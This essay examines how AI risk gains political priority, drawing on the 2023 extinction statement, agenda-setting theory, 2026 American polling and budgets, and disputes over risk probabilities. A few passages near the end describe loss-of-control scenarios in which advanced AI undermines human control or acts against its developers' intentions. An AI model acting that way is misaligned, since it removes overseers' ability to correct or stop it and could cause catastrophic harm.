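# How AI Risk Becomes a Political Priority: Researchers, Developers, Policymakers and the Public

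## The claim that AI risk should be a political priority

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence consensus statement on the dangers of artificial intelligence, signed by many experts. The signatories hold that the world should make it "a global priority" to reduce the danger of AI causing human extinction, and they name pandemics and nuclear war as dangers of the same kind. Later open letters went further, but arguments about how much political attention AI deserves still usually start from this statement.

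The signatories drew as much notice as the wording. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists three winners of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing: Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Martin Hellman. The heads of three frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, also signed: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. No leader of Meta signed. Other signatories included writers of standard AI textbooks, professors at Chinese universities, scholars of pandemics and nuclear technology, and a former president of Estonia.

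The organisers kept the text short on purpose. They wrote in a preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks and that a succinct statement might open up discussion. An online announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, described the aim in terms of the "Overton window", the range of positions people can take in public without losing their standing.

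The statement contains no probability, date or policy, so people with very different views could sign it. One signatory might put the chance of extinction at one in a thousand this century, and another at one in three within a decade. Signatories could support licensing, a treaty, a ban or only more research funding. In the press release, Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, gave more specific views that signatories did not have to share. He said governments should set up institutions before the danger arrives, cooperate as they had over nuclear weapons, and deal with present harms such as misinformation at the same time.

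The sentence also addresses only extinction. Most policy debate uses "AI risk" more broadly, to mean severe, society-wide harm from advanced AI through misuse or loss of human control. Worries about loss of control centre on superintelligence, AI that far outperforms people at nearly all intellectual tasks. A lawmaker who doubts that AI will ever cause extinction can still want to guard against an AI-assisted attack that kills many people.

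### Three meanings of "priority"

Salience measures how much of a priority an issue is for the public, based on how highly people rank it against other issues or whether they name it unprompted. It differs from concern, which is how worried people say they are when a pollster asks about the issue directly. The press release cited a poll in which 61 percent of Americans said that AI threatens humanity's future. That figure measures concern, and someone in the 61 percent could still vote entirely on the cost of living.

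An issue can also be a priority in the sense that it is on the policy agenda, the short list of issues that officials are giving serious attention at a given time. Hearings, speeches and summits are signs that an issue is on the agenda. Or "priority" can mean that a government has committed money and staff to the issue and passed laws that impose obligations.

Zhu (1992), in *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction*, distinguished what audiences find important, what each policymaker prefers, and what policymakers agree on as a body. Zhu called the last the "policy agenda", a narrower use of the term than usual, and argued that budgets are the best measure of it. The three also differ in how hard they are to change. Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues (2009), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective*, examined several decades of government activity in the United States, Belgium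 and Denmark. They found that in each country institutional friction, or procedural resistance to change, increases at later stages of the policy process.

Part of that friction comes from veto points, the stages at which one person or body can stop a measure. In 2023 and 2024, members of the US Congress introduced several hundred bills concerning AI and passed only a handful. AI was plainly on the agenda, but it was hardly a priority in the third sense.

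### The argument for acting together

The signatories named a goal and no route to it. One argument for a route, which can be called the coordination argument, goes like this:

1. Officials have little attention to give, and far more problems than they can take up.
2. They give it to problems on which experts agree, which credible insiders confirm, or about which voters care.
3. Each of these groups, acting alone, is easy to discount.
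4. So researchers, developers and the public must press the same point together.

The third premise needs more explanation. Researchers cannot make a politician lose an election, and a politician who dislikes their advice can usually find an expert who disagrees with it. Developers who warn about their own products may seem to be advertising how powerful those products are, or seeking rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. Voters may be alarmed but disagree about what they want done, and an official can wait for the alarm to pass.

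The evidence on the first premise comes from polls that rank AI against other issues and records of how legislators spend their time. The evidence on the second comes from surveys of AI researchers, disclosures by company staff, and studies of what happens after briefings and election campaigns. The third depends on cases in which one group acted before the others, including responses to earlier global dangers and a researcher's public warning in autumn 2026.

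Even if all three premises are true, they do not fully support the conclusion. Signals from experts, insiders and voters may have to coincide before a government acts, but that would not show that anyone can make them coincide by planning.

### How issues compete

There is good evidence that attention is scarce, at least in the US Congress. Noveck (2025) told a House committee that funding for the legislative branch had grown only 8 percent in a decade, and that 27 percent of the budget now went to the Capitol Police and building renovation. Meanwhile, the Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision, which ended judges' deference to agencies' readings of the law, had moved work on complex subjects from agency specialists to congressional offices. Noveck concluded that Congress lacks the staff, time and analytical capacity for its constitutional role.

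Zhu's theory concerns what scarcity does to the issues themselves. On this account agenda-setting is zero-sum: one issue rises at the expense of others. A network newscast of the time had room for 12 to 15 stories, and survey respondents who could name as many important issues as they liked averaged no more than four or five. Zhu expressed the competition as an equation for the change in the share of the public that puts a given issue first:

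ΔP = b · Σ(M × Qᵢ) − c · Σ(Nᵢ × P)

P is the share of the public most concerned about the main issue, and M is the amount of news about it. Qᵢ is the share most concerned about a competing issue i, and Nᵢ is the amount of news about it. The quantities on the right come from the previous period, and b and c are strengths to be estimated from the data. The first term is recruitment, in which news about the main issue wins over people who had been worried about something else. The second is defection, the same process in reverse.

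Zhu tested the model on 48 weeks of polls and news from June 1990 to April 1991, with three issues: the US budget deficit, the Persian Gulf conflict and the recession. War news drew people away from the deficit after Iraq invaded Kuwait, and again as war approached. In between, around the federal government shutdown of October 1990, deficit news drew people away from the war. But news about the deficit or the war raised concern about the recession, probably because reporters kept speculating about the economic damage. Zhu counted four of the six relationships as fitting the theory, though two of those four were not statistically significant, and the three issues together made up only about 40 percent of what the public named as most important. So competition between issues tends to be zero-sum, but not always. The recession exception may matter most for AI, since an issue that people connect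 to jobs or security could gain from news about those subjects instead of losing to it.

Public attention is hard to win and hard to keep. *Up and Down with Ecology* (Downs, 1972) describes an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages. First, a bad condition exists but alarms only some experts or interest groups. Second, the public discovers the problem, often after dramatic events, and is confident that society can solve it. Third, people realise what a solution would cost, and that some of them benefit from the arrangements that cause the problem. Fourth, interest declines as people grow discouraged, feel threatened or get bored. Fifth, the issue enters a long period of reduced attention with occasional revivals. One of Downs's examples was poverty in the United States. It had faded as a central public issue, but the Office of Economic Opportunity, which the government had created while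 interest was high, was still running programmes.

Downs thought the cycle applied to problems with three features: most people do not suffer from them directly, their causes benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and they are not, or are no longer, exciting in themselves. AI risk fits the first two fairly well. Few people have suffered severe harm from advanced AI, while many use AI products and some large companies profit from them. The third is harder to judge, because there are no pictures of a catastrophe that has not happened, but films about one have drawn large audiences for decades.

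Downs offered the cycle as an observation and did not test it. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested it by coding 2,071 events in which the US federal government created, replaced or abolished an organisation between 1933 and 1982. Almost every policy area had a peak decade, although some peaks were low. Natural resources had 29 percent of its activity in its busiest decade, compared with the 20 percent that an even spread over five decades would give. In five areas that allowed a comparison, activity averaged 66 percent more after the peak decade than before it. Some of that increase may reflect the growth of government, and a new office does not prove that policy improved. Still, the finding suggests that a short burst of attention can have lasting effects if officials set up organisations while it lasts.

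Whether they build anything depends on what is ready at the time. John Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* is the standard account of this. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis summarise its central metaphor as three streams. In the problem stream, people come to see a condition as a matter for government. In the policy stream, specialists develop proposals. The politics stream consists of elections, shifts in public mood and pressure from interest groups. A policy window is a short period when a problem, a ready proposal and political will coincide, making a decision possible.

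*Essays on Policy Dynamics* (Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues, 2006) shows that in the late 1960s, as riots swept American cities, three trends began to move together: press coverage of crime, the share of Americans calling it the country's most important problem, and congressional hearings on it. The Johnson administration had grant programmes to offer state and local governments. Congress passed a major crime act in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. Afterwards the three trends stopped moving together. This is about as good a precedent as the coordination argument has, but Baumgartner and colleagues could not tell which trend drove the others, and nothing in their account suggests that anyone had arranged the timing.

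A focusing event is a sudden occurrence, such as an accident or a public warning, that draws attention to a problem. It may open a policy window, but often does not. Signé (2026), in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, reviews research by Thomas Birkland, which found that an event's effect depended on existing public interest, how clear the causes and harms were, and whether organised groups were ready to use the moment. In Kingdon's terms, the 2023 statement affected the problem and politics streams but added nothing to the policy stream.

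In *The Politics of Disequilibrium*, Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones (1991) ask why policy stays the same for decades and then changes abruptly. Their main example is civilian nuclear power. They recall that Americans in 1955 expected it to produce electricity "too cheap to meter", but two decades later thought it dangerous and somehow devious. During the hopeful years, a "policy monopoly" ran the field, meaning a closed set of institutions and interests supported by a favourable public image. As long as outsiders accepted that image, they stayed away, and the specialists could absorb small pressures for change. Opponents then spread an image of danger and environmental damage. Politicians and agencies that had left the subject alone now felt entitled to intervene, each intervention attracted more attention, and the monopoly began to collapse.

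The theory also qualifies the first premise. Congress and the president can handle only one or a few prominent issues at a time, but communities of specialists handle thousands of others at once, out of public view. Small changes happen in these communities all the time without a campaign, so an official who wants modest rules on AI testing might prefer that the public not notice. Large changes require attention from Congress and the president, and even then, Baumgartner and colleagues note, opponents often weaken a reform at the decision stage.

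### The actors, and whom officials heed

*Researchers* include academics, scientists inside companies and staff of independent institutes. They supply evidence and, where it exists, consensus. Both expertise and stories seem to get legislators' attention. In an experiment on US state legislators, Schiff (2023) found that expert information about AI policy raised engagement by 28 percent over a control group and narratives raised it by 34 percent, a difference too small to show that either works better. The study measured engagement by whether legislators clicked on links and registered for or attended a webinar, not by how they voted.

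*Lawmakers and officials* make the decisions and choose which signals from voters to follow. *Who Leads?* (Barberá, Casas and colleagues, 2019) compared the timing of Twitter messages by members of Congress and by the public. It found that legislators follow public discussion more often than they lead it, though they respond more to their own supporters than to people in general. On AI, *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) found that policymakers' attention follows the public's only when the public is discussing the economic side of AI, not its ethical implications. This is a problem for the second premise, since voters' fear of catastrophe may influence policymakers less than their fear of losing jobs.

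Campaign groups try to connect researchers, developers, policymakers and the public. The Center for AI Safety does research and advocacy and also organises statements. Other groups lobby, run advertisements or protest.

Frontier developers know things that outsiders cannot easily find out, such as how a model behaved in tests before its release. Officials would benefit most if developers or their staff candidly told outsiders what they believe and know about the dangers of their systems, including information that could hurt the company. Doing so would require them to risk much more than a chief executive did by signing a one-sentence statement in 2023.

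*Industry opponents of regulation* include some developers, investors and trade associations. They argue that the most serious risks are speculative, that strict rules would protect large incumbents from competition, and that a country that slows its companies will fall behind foreign rivals. A company may warn about AI in general while lobbying against a particular bill.

The third premise looks weakest for these companies. Signé describes work by Khanal and colleagues, who call large technology firms "super policy entrepreneurs" because they act in all three of Kingdon's streams at once. The firms promote some problems over others, present their own platforms as solutions, and pay for lobbying and research. Officials may well dismiss a company's warning as self-serving, but they find its influence over policy much harder to ignore.

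## Measuring where AI risk stands among other issues

In the autumn of 2026, American pollsters' figures for the importance of AI ranged from 91% to 1%. In late September, 91% of the 1,202 adults surveyed by Quinnipiac University considered AI guardrails important, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). After the November elections, Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said AI was "literally the bottom option at one percent" among the things that drove people's votes, as Mills reported in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (2026).

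The two figures are compatible because Quinnipiac's comes close to measuring concern, while Cygnal's measures salience. Much of the disagreement over how strongly the public cares about AI comes from quoting one kind of figure as if it were the other.

Neither figure measures concern about AI risk specifically. Pollsters usually ask about "AI", "tech/AI" or data centers, and someone who picks one of these may be thinking of layoffs or electricity bills. Most published figures for AI therefore overstate how many people are thinking of severe, society-wide harm.

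### Worry and importance

The simplest method is to ask people how worried they are about an issue, but respondents don't have to choose among issues and can say they worry about all of them. Word & Brown's *Healthcare Tops U.S. Domestic Concerns as Overall Worry Declines, Gallup Finds* (2026) reports that when Gallup asked Americans about 16 issues that year, a majority expressed at least some worry about every one. The share who worried "a great deal" averaged 43% across the list, down from 46% the year before. Because average worry can fall three points in a year, a three-point change in worry about AI is hard to interpret without comparing it with changes on the other issues.

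Asking how important an issue is to someone's vote works somewhat better, but it has the same problem. Kiley, Shepard and colleagues (2026), in *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged*, report a Pew Research Center survey of 5,062 adults, including 3,917 registered voters, from September 28 to October 4. Among the voters, 84% called the economy very important to their vote, 73% the future of democracy, 68% healthcare, 62% education, 59% immigration and 57% foreign policy. Since majorities called each of these six issues very important, a majority for AI risk would not distinguish it much from other issues.

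Polls get lower percentages when they use a stronger label for importance. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that when Gallup asked registered voters from October 1 to 19 which issues were "extremely important", the economy, healthcare and the Iran war ranked highest. *Key Issues Shaping American Voters' Choices* (Khatib, 2026) lists the same top three issues, with the economy and healthcare at 50% each. It also reports that 84% of respondents to Pew's poll found the economy "extremely important", but Pew's label was "very important". This difference in wording probably explains most of the 34-point gap.

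On Gallup's October list of issues, 30% of voters rated data-center construction extremely important, EconoTimes reported. That is a respectable share next to 47% for Iran, but people object to data centers because of water, power prices and the buildings' appearance as well as AI.

A poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC asked 1,119 adults about AI itself from October 8 to 12, and 35% named it among the most important issues in their vote. More named the economy (85%), the cost of living (84%), health care (69%) and the Iran war (64%), leaving AI last of the five by 29 points. These figures add up to 337%, so the average respondent named more than three of the five issues.

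### Belief and ranking in the same voters

Comparing concern in one poll with salience in another leaves open whether the worried people are the ones who rank the issue. A poll by *The Argument*, an online magazine, asked the same people about both. It covered 3,008 registered voters from May 29 to June 3, 2026. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, that 6% listed AI as one of their two top issues, and that 25% held the first view without ranking AI. Subtraction fills in the rest:

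| % of registered voters | AI in top two issues | AI not in top two | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Think extinction from AI likely | 2 | 25 | 27 |
| Do not say so | 4 | 69 | 73 |
| All | 6 | 94 | 100 |

People who expect AI to end humanity were hardly more likely than others to make it a priority. About 7% of them (2 in 27) ranked AI among their top two issues, compared with between 5% and 6% of everyone else (4 in 73).

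The 2-point difference is sensitive to rounding because it is small compared with the two rounded numbers it comes from. The 27% could be anything from 26.5% to 27.5%, and the 25% anything from 24.5% to 25.5%, so the true difference is between 1 and 3 points, and the share of believers who ranked AI is between about 4% and 11%. The cell also has only about 60 respondents, so chance alone could explain the gap between believers and the rest. Even at 11%, roughly nine in ten believers put two other issues first.

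A rough projection shows what this means for a campaign that tries only to convince more people that AI could cause extinction. Let b be the share of voters who believe it, r₁ the rate at which believers rank AI, and r₀ the rate for everyone else:

share ranking AI = b · r₁ + (1 − b) · r₀

With b at 27%, r₁ at 7.4% and r₀ at 5.5%, the formula gives 6%, matching the poll. If the campaign doubled belief to 54% and new believers ranked AI at the same rate as existing ones, the result would be 6.5%. If it convinced every voter, the result would be 7.4%. If it instead left belief at 27% but doubled the rate at which believers rank AI, the result would be 8%, higher than if every voter believed.

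The projection assumes that new believers would resemble existing ones, which may be wrong. Whatever changed their minds, such as an accident or a warning from someone they trust, might also move AI up their list of priorities. Jain attributes the gap to the danger staying theoretical for voters until they see AI's effects in their own lives, and says opinion can move fast once they do. As evidence, Jain cites voters' views on automation. They opposed banning it in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed the results with Jain, worried that only a crisis would change the issue's salience.

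A sceptic can read the same table differently. It is easy to tell a pollster "likely", and perhaps many of the 27% do not believe it strongly enough for it to affect what they do. Or they may believe it but see nothing that Congress could do about it, in which case it is reasonable to put the cost of living first. The poll cannot distinguish between these explanations. People whose belief is shallow would need better evidence, while those who think nothing can be done would need a proposal they found believable.

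In the bottom row, of the roughly 6% of voters who ranked AI, about two-thirds (4% of all voters) did not think extinction likely. Most people who already treat AI as a priority therefore seem to have some other reason, which fits Schiff's finding that policymakers follow the public on the economic side of AI.

### With a list and without one

Asking people to name their top issue forces a choice, but their answers depend on whether they see a list. The Pew Research Center (2026) showed the size of this effect in July 2026, when it asked 3,554 adults which one issue they would most like to hear the candidates for Congress in their district talk about. One group of 1,793 people answered in their own words, while the other 1,761 chose from five issues or wrote in another.

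Among respondents who were not given a list of answers, 27% gave an answer about the economy, 4% mentioned healthcare and 2% mentioned technology or AI. Among those given a list, 47% chose the economy and 19% chose healthcare. AI was not on the list, and too few people wrote it in for Pew to report it separately. 27% of those without the list gave no answer, compared with 2% of those who had it. Open questions pick up what is already on people's minds but miss people who have a view and need a prompt to recall it.

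The 2% amounts to roughly 36 people. It is easy to miss because the chart in Pew's article on the survey, *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026), shows only answers that reached 4%.

Many polls with a fixed list of issues leave out AI. Rasmussen Reports' *Questions* (2026) gives the wording of a February poll in which 1,061 likely midterm voters chose among the economy, immigration, national security, health care, education, energy policy, taxes and climate change. The economy got 48% and climate change 2%, according to Rasmussen Reports' *Midterms 2026* (2026). Respondents could not choose AI, so the poll is not evidence that voters ignored it.

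The most demanding test of an issue's standing is to ask people, without listing options, to name the country's most important problem. Gallup (2026) asks Americans this every month and accepts more than one answer. Among 1,200 adults interviewed from July 1 to 19, 28% named the government or poor leadership and 12% named immigration. The category nearest to AI, "advancement of computers/technology", rounded to zero, which means fewer than about six people named it. It reached 1% in April and rounded to zero in the year's other months through July. The Economist/YouGov (2026) asked 1,403 registered voters much the same question from October 10 to 12, a few weeks after a researcher's widely reported warning about AI. Its results have no AI category, so any answers about AI were counted under "other", which stood at 2%, or under another heading such as the economy.

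Other major dangers score little better than AI. In Gallup's July poll, the environment, pollution and climate change together got 1%, diseases rounded to zero, and nuclear weapons had no category of their own. Dangers that are not hurting people at the time normally score low on this question, so a low score does not distinguish AI from the risks that the 2023 statement compared it with.

People outside the United States also tend to name immediate problems. Gallup's *The World's Most Important Problem* (2026) found that the economy, work, governance and safety were the most common answers across 107 countries. Gallup interviewed about 1,000 people aged 15 and over in each country between March and October 2025, according to Axios' *The economy is the world's most important problem, but not America's* (2026). Politics was the top answer in the United States and only eight other countries.

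The series to watch are the Ipsos Issues Index for Britain, which uses an open question, and the Eurobarometer for the European Union, in which people choose up to two issues from a list. Their figures are not comparable, because open and list questions produced different results in Pew's split sample.

### After the vote, and inside Congress

People polled before an election have to predict their own motives. Exit polls reach people who have just voted, so pollsters don't have to guess who will turn out, but each poll has room for only a few questions, which its sponsors choose in advance. In 2026 the exit poll for the Ohio Senate race included a question on data centers. CBS News (2026) reported that voters who opposed building them in their community backed the Democrat, Sherrod Brown, who won. This does not show that data centers affected how people voted, because Brown also led among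 voters who rated the economy badly, many of whom may also have opposed data centers.

When Cygnal asked respondents directly about their motives for voting, AI came last with 1%. Mills reported that when the same respondents were asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, they put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies. This suggests that many voters would welcome a crackdown on AI, even though few would vote to get one. A politician who read only the first answer could miss this and conclude that AI is safe to ignore.

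The same distinction applies to Pew's question about officials who support building data centers in the voter's area. Kiley and colleagues found that 61% of voters disliked such officials and 8% liked them. This shows which side is popular, but not how many voters would change their vote over the issue.

Surveys of legislative staff cover people closer to policy decisions, since staff choose what reaches a member's desk. Ahead of the midterms, Punchbowl News asked senior Capitol Hill staff to name the three issues they believed would be most important to Americans deciding whom to vote for. Inflation and the cost of living came first, named by 93%, while 14% named energy and 6% named artificial intelligence and data centers, with little difference between the parties.

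This 6% is the share of staff who expected AI to be among voters' top three issues, and is a different measure from the 6% in *The Argument*'s poll. Staff might consider AI a serious danger themselves and still not expect voters to rank it that high, so the survey measures the electoral pressure they perceive, not their own priorities.

The main readings from 2026 compare as follows:

| Reading | When | Who | What they did | AI's score |
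| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AP-NORC, in EconoTimes | October 8–12 | 1,119 adults | Named several important issues | 35% |
| Gallup, in EconoTimes | October 1–19 | Registered voters | Rated issues "extremely important" | 30% (data-center construction) |
| *The Argument*, in Jain | May 29–June 3 | 3,008 registered voters | Named their top two issues | 6% |
| Punchbowl News | Before the midterms | Senior Hill staff | Predicted voters' top three issues | 6% (AI and data centers) |
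| Pew Research Center | July 6–12 | 1,793 adults | Named one issue, without a list | 2% (technology and AI) |
| Cygnal, in Mills | After November 3 | Voters | Said what drove their vote | 1% |
| Gallup | July 1–19 | 1,200 adults | Named the country's top problem, without a list | Below 0.5% (technology) |

The scores are lower when respondents have to make a harder choice. The dates and samples differ too much for the table to show a trend.

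### Bills, speeches and budgets

Yearly counts of the bills, hearings and speeches that mention AI measure the policy agenda itself, and anyone can compile them from the legislative record. But bills are easy to introduce, as the hundreds on AI that Congress never passed suggest, and a rising count may show only that members want to be on record. A keyword search also counts a bill on deepfakes the same as a bill on loss of control, and a speech against regulation the same as a speech for it. Hearings are a better measure because committees have limited time, and votes are better still because opponents have to turn up.

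Zhu preferred budgets as a measure, and the argument for them is that a legislature cannot spend the same money twice. For fiscal year 2024, the US Congress allotted up to $10 million to the new US AI Safety Institute, which the government renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. In the same year, Congress gave about $2.6 billion to the National Nuclear Security Administration's work against the spread of nuclear weapons. BARDA, the agency that funds the development of vaccines and drugs against pandemics and biological attacks, got about $1 billion. The Department of Energy's office for renewable energy and efficiency, one of the main federal bodies working to cut emissions, got about $3.5 billion. These amounts are about 100 to 350 times the AI institute's. Britain started with more, giving £100 million in 2023 to the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute.

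These amounts are old enough to serve only as orders of magnitude, and the ratios exaggerate the difference in priority because BARDA has to pay for clinical trials and factories, while an AI institute mostly needs staff and computing power. A law that made developers pay for outside audits could also do more than a large institute, yet it would hardly show in the government's budget. The choice of comparison matters too, since the AI institutes look well funded next to the Biological Weapons Convention's support unit, which has about four people.

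Americans name climate change and disease about as rarely as AI when answering Gallup's open question, yet the government spends billions on them. These dangers therefore differ from AI more in the institutions that governments have already built for them than in current public attention. Some of those institutions date from periods when attention was much higher, as one would expect from Peters and Hogwood's work, so permanent public alarm is probably the wrong target for someone who wants AI risk to become a priority.

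### Telling a real rise from a false one

No single number would settle whether AI risk had become a priority, but some changes would be hard to explain in any other way:

- AI reaches 3% or more in Gallup's open question and stays there for six months. The threshold is a matter of judgment, but it would put AI clearly above climate change in the July 2026 results.
- The share of believers in *The Argument*'s poll who rank AI among their top two issues rises well above the 11% that rounding allows, say to 20%.
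- More senior Hill staff expect AI to matter to voters than expect energy to, which would have taken more than 14% in Punchbowl's survey.
- Fewer people reject both parties on AI. Daniller and colleagues found that 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy, while the next highest figure among 12 subjects was 33%, for the budget deficit. A fall would suggest that the parties had taken positions that voters recognised.
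- A legislature gives an AI institute a mandate in law and a recurring budget, and both survive a change of government.
- A law obliges developers to do something costly, and an agency penalises one that does not.

The last two count for most, because only they involve public money or legal obligations. They could also happen without the first four.

Other signs of priority are much weaker than they look. A video with fifty million views may have reached far fewer people, many of them outside the country whose laws the campaigner wants to change, and a view can last only a few seconds. Worry is high about almost any issue when pollsters ask about it directly. Support for regulation can also be high when AI is a low priority for voters. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% backed independent safety standards for AI even if they slowed development, but six weeks later Cygnal found AI at the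 bottom of voters' motives.

A change of method can also look like a change of opinion. YouGov's *Most important issues facing the US* notes that since June 2025 respondents have chosen their top issue from the full list. Before that, they rated each issue and then chose among those they had rated equally important. A trend line spanning that date would mix the effect of the new method with any change in opinion.

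Sudden jumps in public concern are the hardest to judge. In June 2022, the month after a gunman killed children and teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, 55% of voters called gun policy extremely important, level with the economy. By October the figure had fallen 17 points (Gallup, 2022). But Congress had passed a federal law on gun violence in June, so anyone who waited to see whether the attention would last would have missed the vote.

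## Making the case for ranking AI risk with pandemics and nuclear war

A minister who doubts that AI risk belongs with pandemics and nuclear war would want to know how much harm AI could do, how likely that harm is, and how soon it could happen. The minister would also ask whether government action would reduce the danger and how much governments already spend on reducing it.

In late 2023, US senators received written statements with very different views of AI risk for a forum on "doomsday scenarios". One came from Bourgon (2023), who headed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how to make smarter-than-human AI safe. Bourgon wrote that building such AI with current knowledge would most likely end in human extinction. Bourgon said that no existing system posed that threat, but that a growing number of researchers expected AI to match people at most cognitive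 tasks within a decade, perhaps within a few years. Bourgon asked for compulsory tests for dangerous capabilities, a register of advanced chips, and a federal office with power to license the most advanced systems.

A week later Omaar (2023), an analyst at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology think tank, reminded the senators that people had feared new technologies before. For example, physicists had once published papers on whether a particle accelerator might create black holes. Omaar also thought AI safety research was too limited to support a scientific consensus. But policymakers could not tell which experts were right, so Omaar still wanted them to study the threats and proposed an institute to watch for human-level AI and prepare a response.

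The question about spending is the easiest to answer. In 2024, Congress gave its AI safety institute at most a hundredth of what it spent on either pandemic or nuclear risk. When little has been spent on a problem, the first projects may be unusually good value, if someone can identify projects that would work.

### The expected-harm calculation

The usual way to combine the size of a harm with its likelihood is to multiply them. About 8 billion people are alive, so a 1% chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade gives 80 million expected deaths. This is an average over a 99% chance that nobody dies this way and a 1% chance that everybody does.

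| Danger over ten years | Assumed chance | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extinction from AI, low assumption | 0.01% | 8 billion | 800,000 |
| Pandemic as deadly as Covid-19 | 22% | 15 million | 3.3 million |
| Full-scale US–Russian nuclear war | 1% | 5 billion | 50 million |
| Extinction from AI, middle assumption | 1% | 8 billion | 80 million |
| Extinction from AI, high assumption | 10% | 8 billion | 800 million |

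The pandemic row has the best evidence. Statistical studies of past epidemics put the chance of one as deadly as Covid-19 at roughly 2 to 3% a year, and the World Health Organization estimated about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. The row leaves out engineered pandemics, which could be far worse. For nuclear war, models of soot, sunlight and harvests suggest that more than 5 billion people could die, mostly of hunger. The 1% probability is only an assumption, and at 10% the expected toll would be 500 million deaths.

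On these numbers, AI ranks below both other dangers if the chance of extinction is under about 0.04%, between them if it is up to about 0.6%, and above both if it is higher. Nobody can measure the chance well enough to say which ranking is right. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) cites a study in which sceptics put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 0.1% and a "concerned" group put it at 25%. Multiplying by 8 billion people gives 8 million expected deaths on the sceptics' estimate and 2 billion on the concerned group's.

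The ranking also depends on which harm is being measured. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament for AI experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting world events. The median superforecaster put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.38% from AI and about 0.07% from nuclear war. But for a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, the same group put the chance at 4% from nuclear war and about 2% from AI. A minister who cares about any catastrophe on that scale, not only extinction, could accept these forecasts and still rank nuclear war above AI.

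Treating these dangers as competing priorities may be a mistake. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that existing AI systems can worsen other existential risks even if they never become uncontrollable. If AI makes it easier to build a pathogen, some pandemic risk is also AI risk. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts that governments commissioned after a 2023 summit.

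Loss of control is more uncertain. Bengio and colleagues say it would require AI systems that can undermine human control, tend to use that ability, and are deployed where they have the opportunity. They judged in February 2026 that systems lacked the necessary abilities but were improving in relevant areas. Some experts they cite consider human extinction plausible, while others think AI will never develop the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

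### Probabilities without a method

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would tell the minister to ignore the AI rows of the table. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. One is to count similar past events, as car insurers do, but no past event resembles extinction by AI. Another is to calculate from a reliable model, as astronomers do with asteroids, but no such model exists for technology and politics. That leaves personal judgment, but the middle half of AI experts' estimates in the 2022 tournament ranged from 0.25% to 12%.

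A good track record also can't show whose estimates of rare dangers to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives a probability below a floor ε, here 1%. The two differ only on events with a true probability below ε, which make up a fraction ε of the total. Their average logarithmic scores, a standard measure of accuracy, differ by roughly ε on those events and so by roughly ε² over all events. The random noise in an average over N forecasts is about √(0.1/N), so N has to be on the order of 1/ε⁴, or 100 million forecasts, for the noise to be much smaller than the gap. With the Brier score, another common measure, it takes about a trillion. A forecaster who gives one-in-a-million dangers a 1% chance could therefore have an excellent record for life.

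They also make the political argument that a government owes people a reason when it restricts what they may do, and that reasonable people don't have to accept forecasters' feeling that the risk is 3% as a reason.

Much of this is right, and nobody should present 1% to a minister as a measurement, but that doesn't justify using zero. One reader of the essay pointed out that the same uncertainty applies to Narayanan and Kapoor's own claim, made with some confidence, that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. Narayanan and Kapoor also advised anyone who did use the tournament's numbers to prefer the superforecasters' estimates to those of the AI experts. Events have weakened that advice. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026), the philosopher Dan Williams recalls that superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the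 International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI reached it in July of that year. The superforecasters underestimated AI's mathematical ability, which is different from underestimating its danger, but the error makes their lower risk estimate a poor default.

A different reply is that governments already plan for nuclear war, even though nobody can measure its probability either. Narayanan and Kapoor answer this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) by distinguishing two kinds of uncertainty. They argue that the chance of nuclear war depends on future events, so more research will not bring it to zero. They call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI acts against its developers' or users' intentions with disastrous results, a speculative risk because its true chance may already be zero and research could show this. They compare it to the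 asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, until better measurements effectively ruled out an impact.

The distinction is useful, but the asteroid is an odd example to use in arguing against action. Astronomers took the 2% chance of impact seriously and kept observing, because finding out more took little effort and a mistake could have done great harm.

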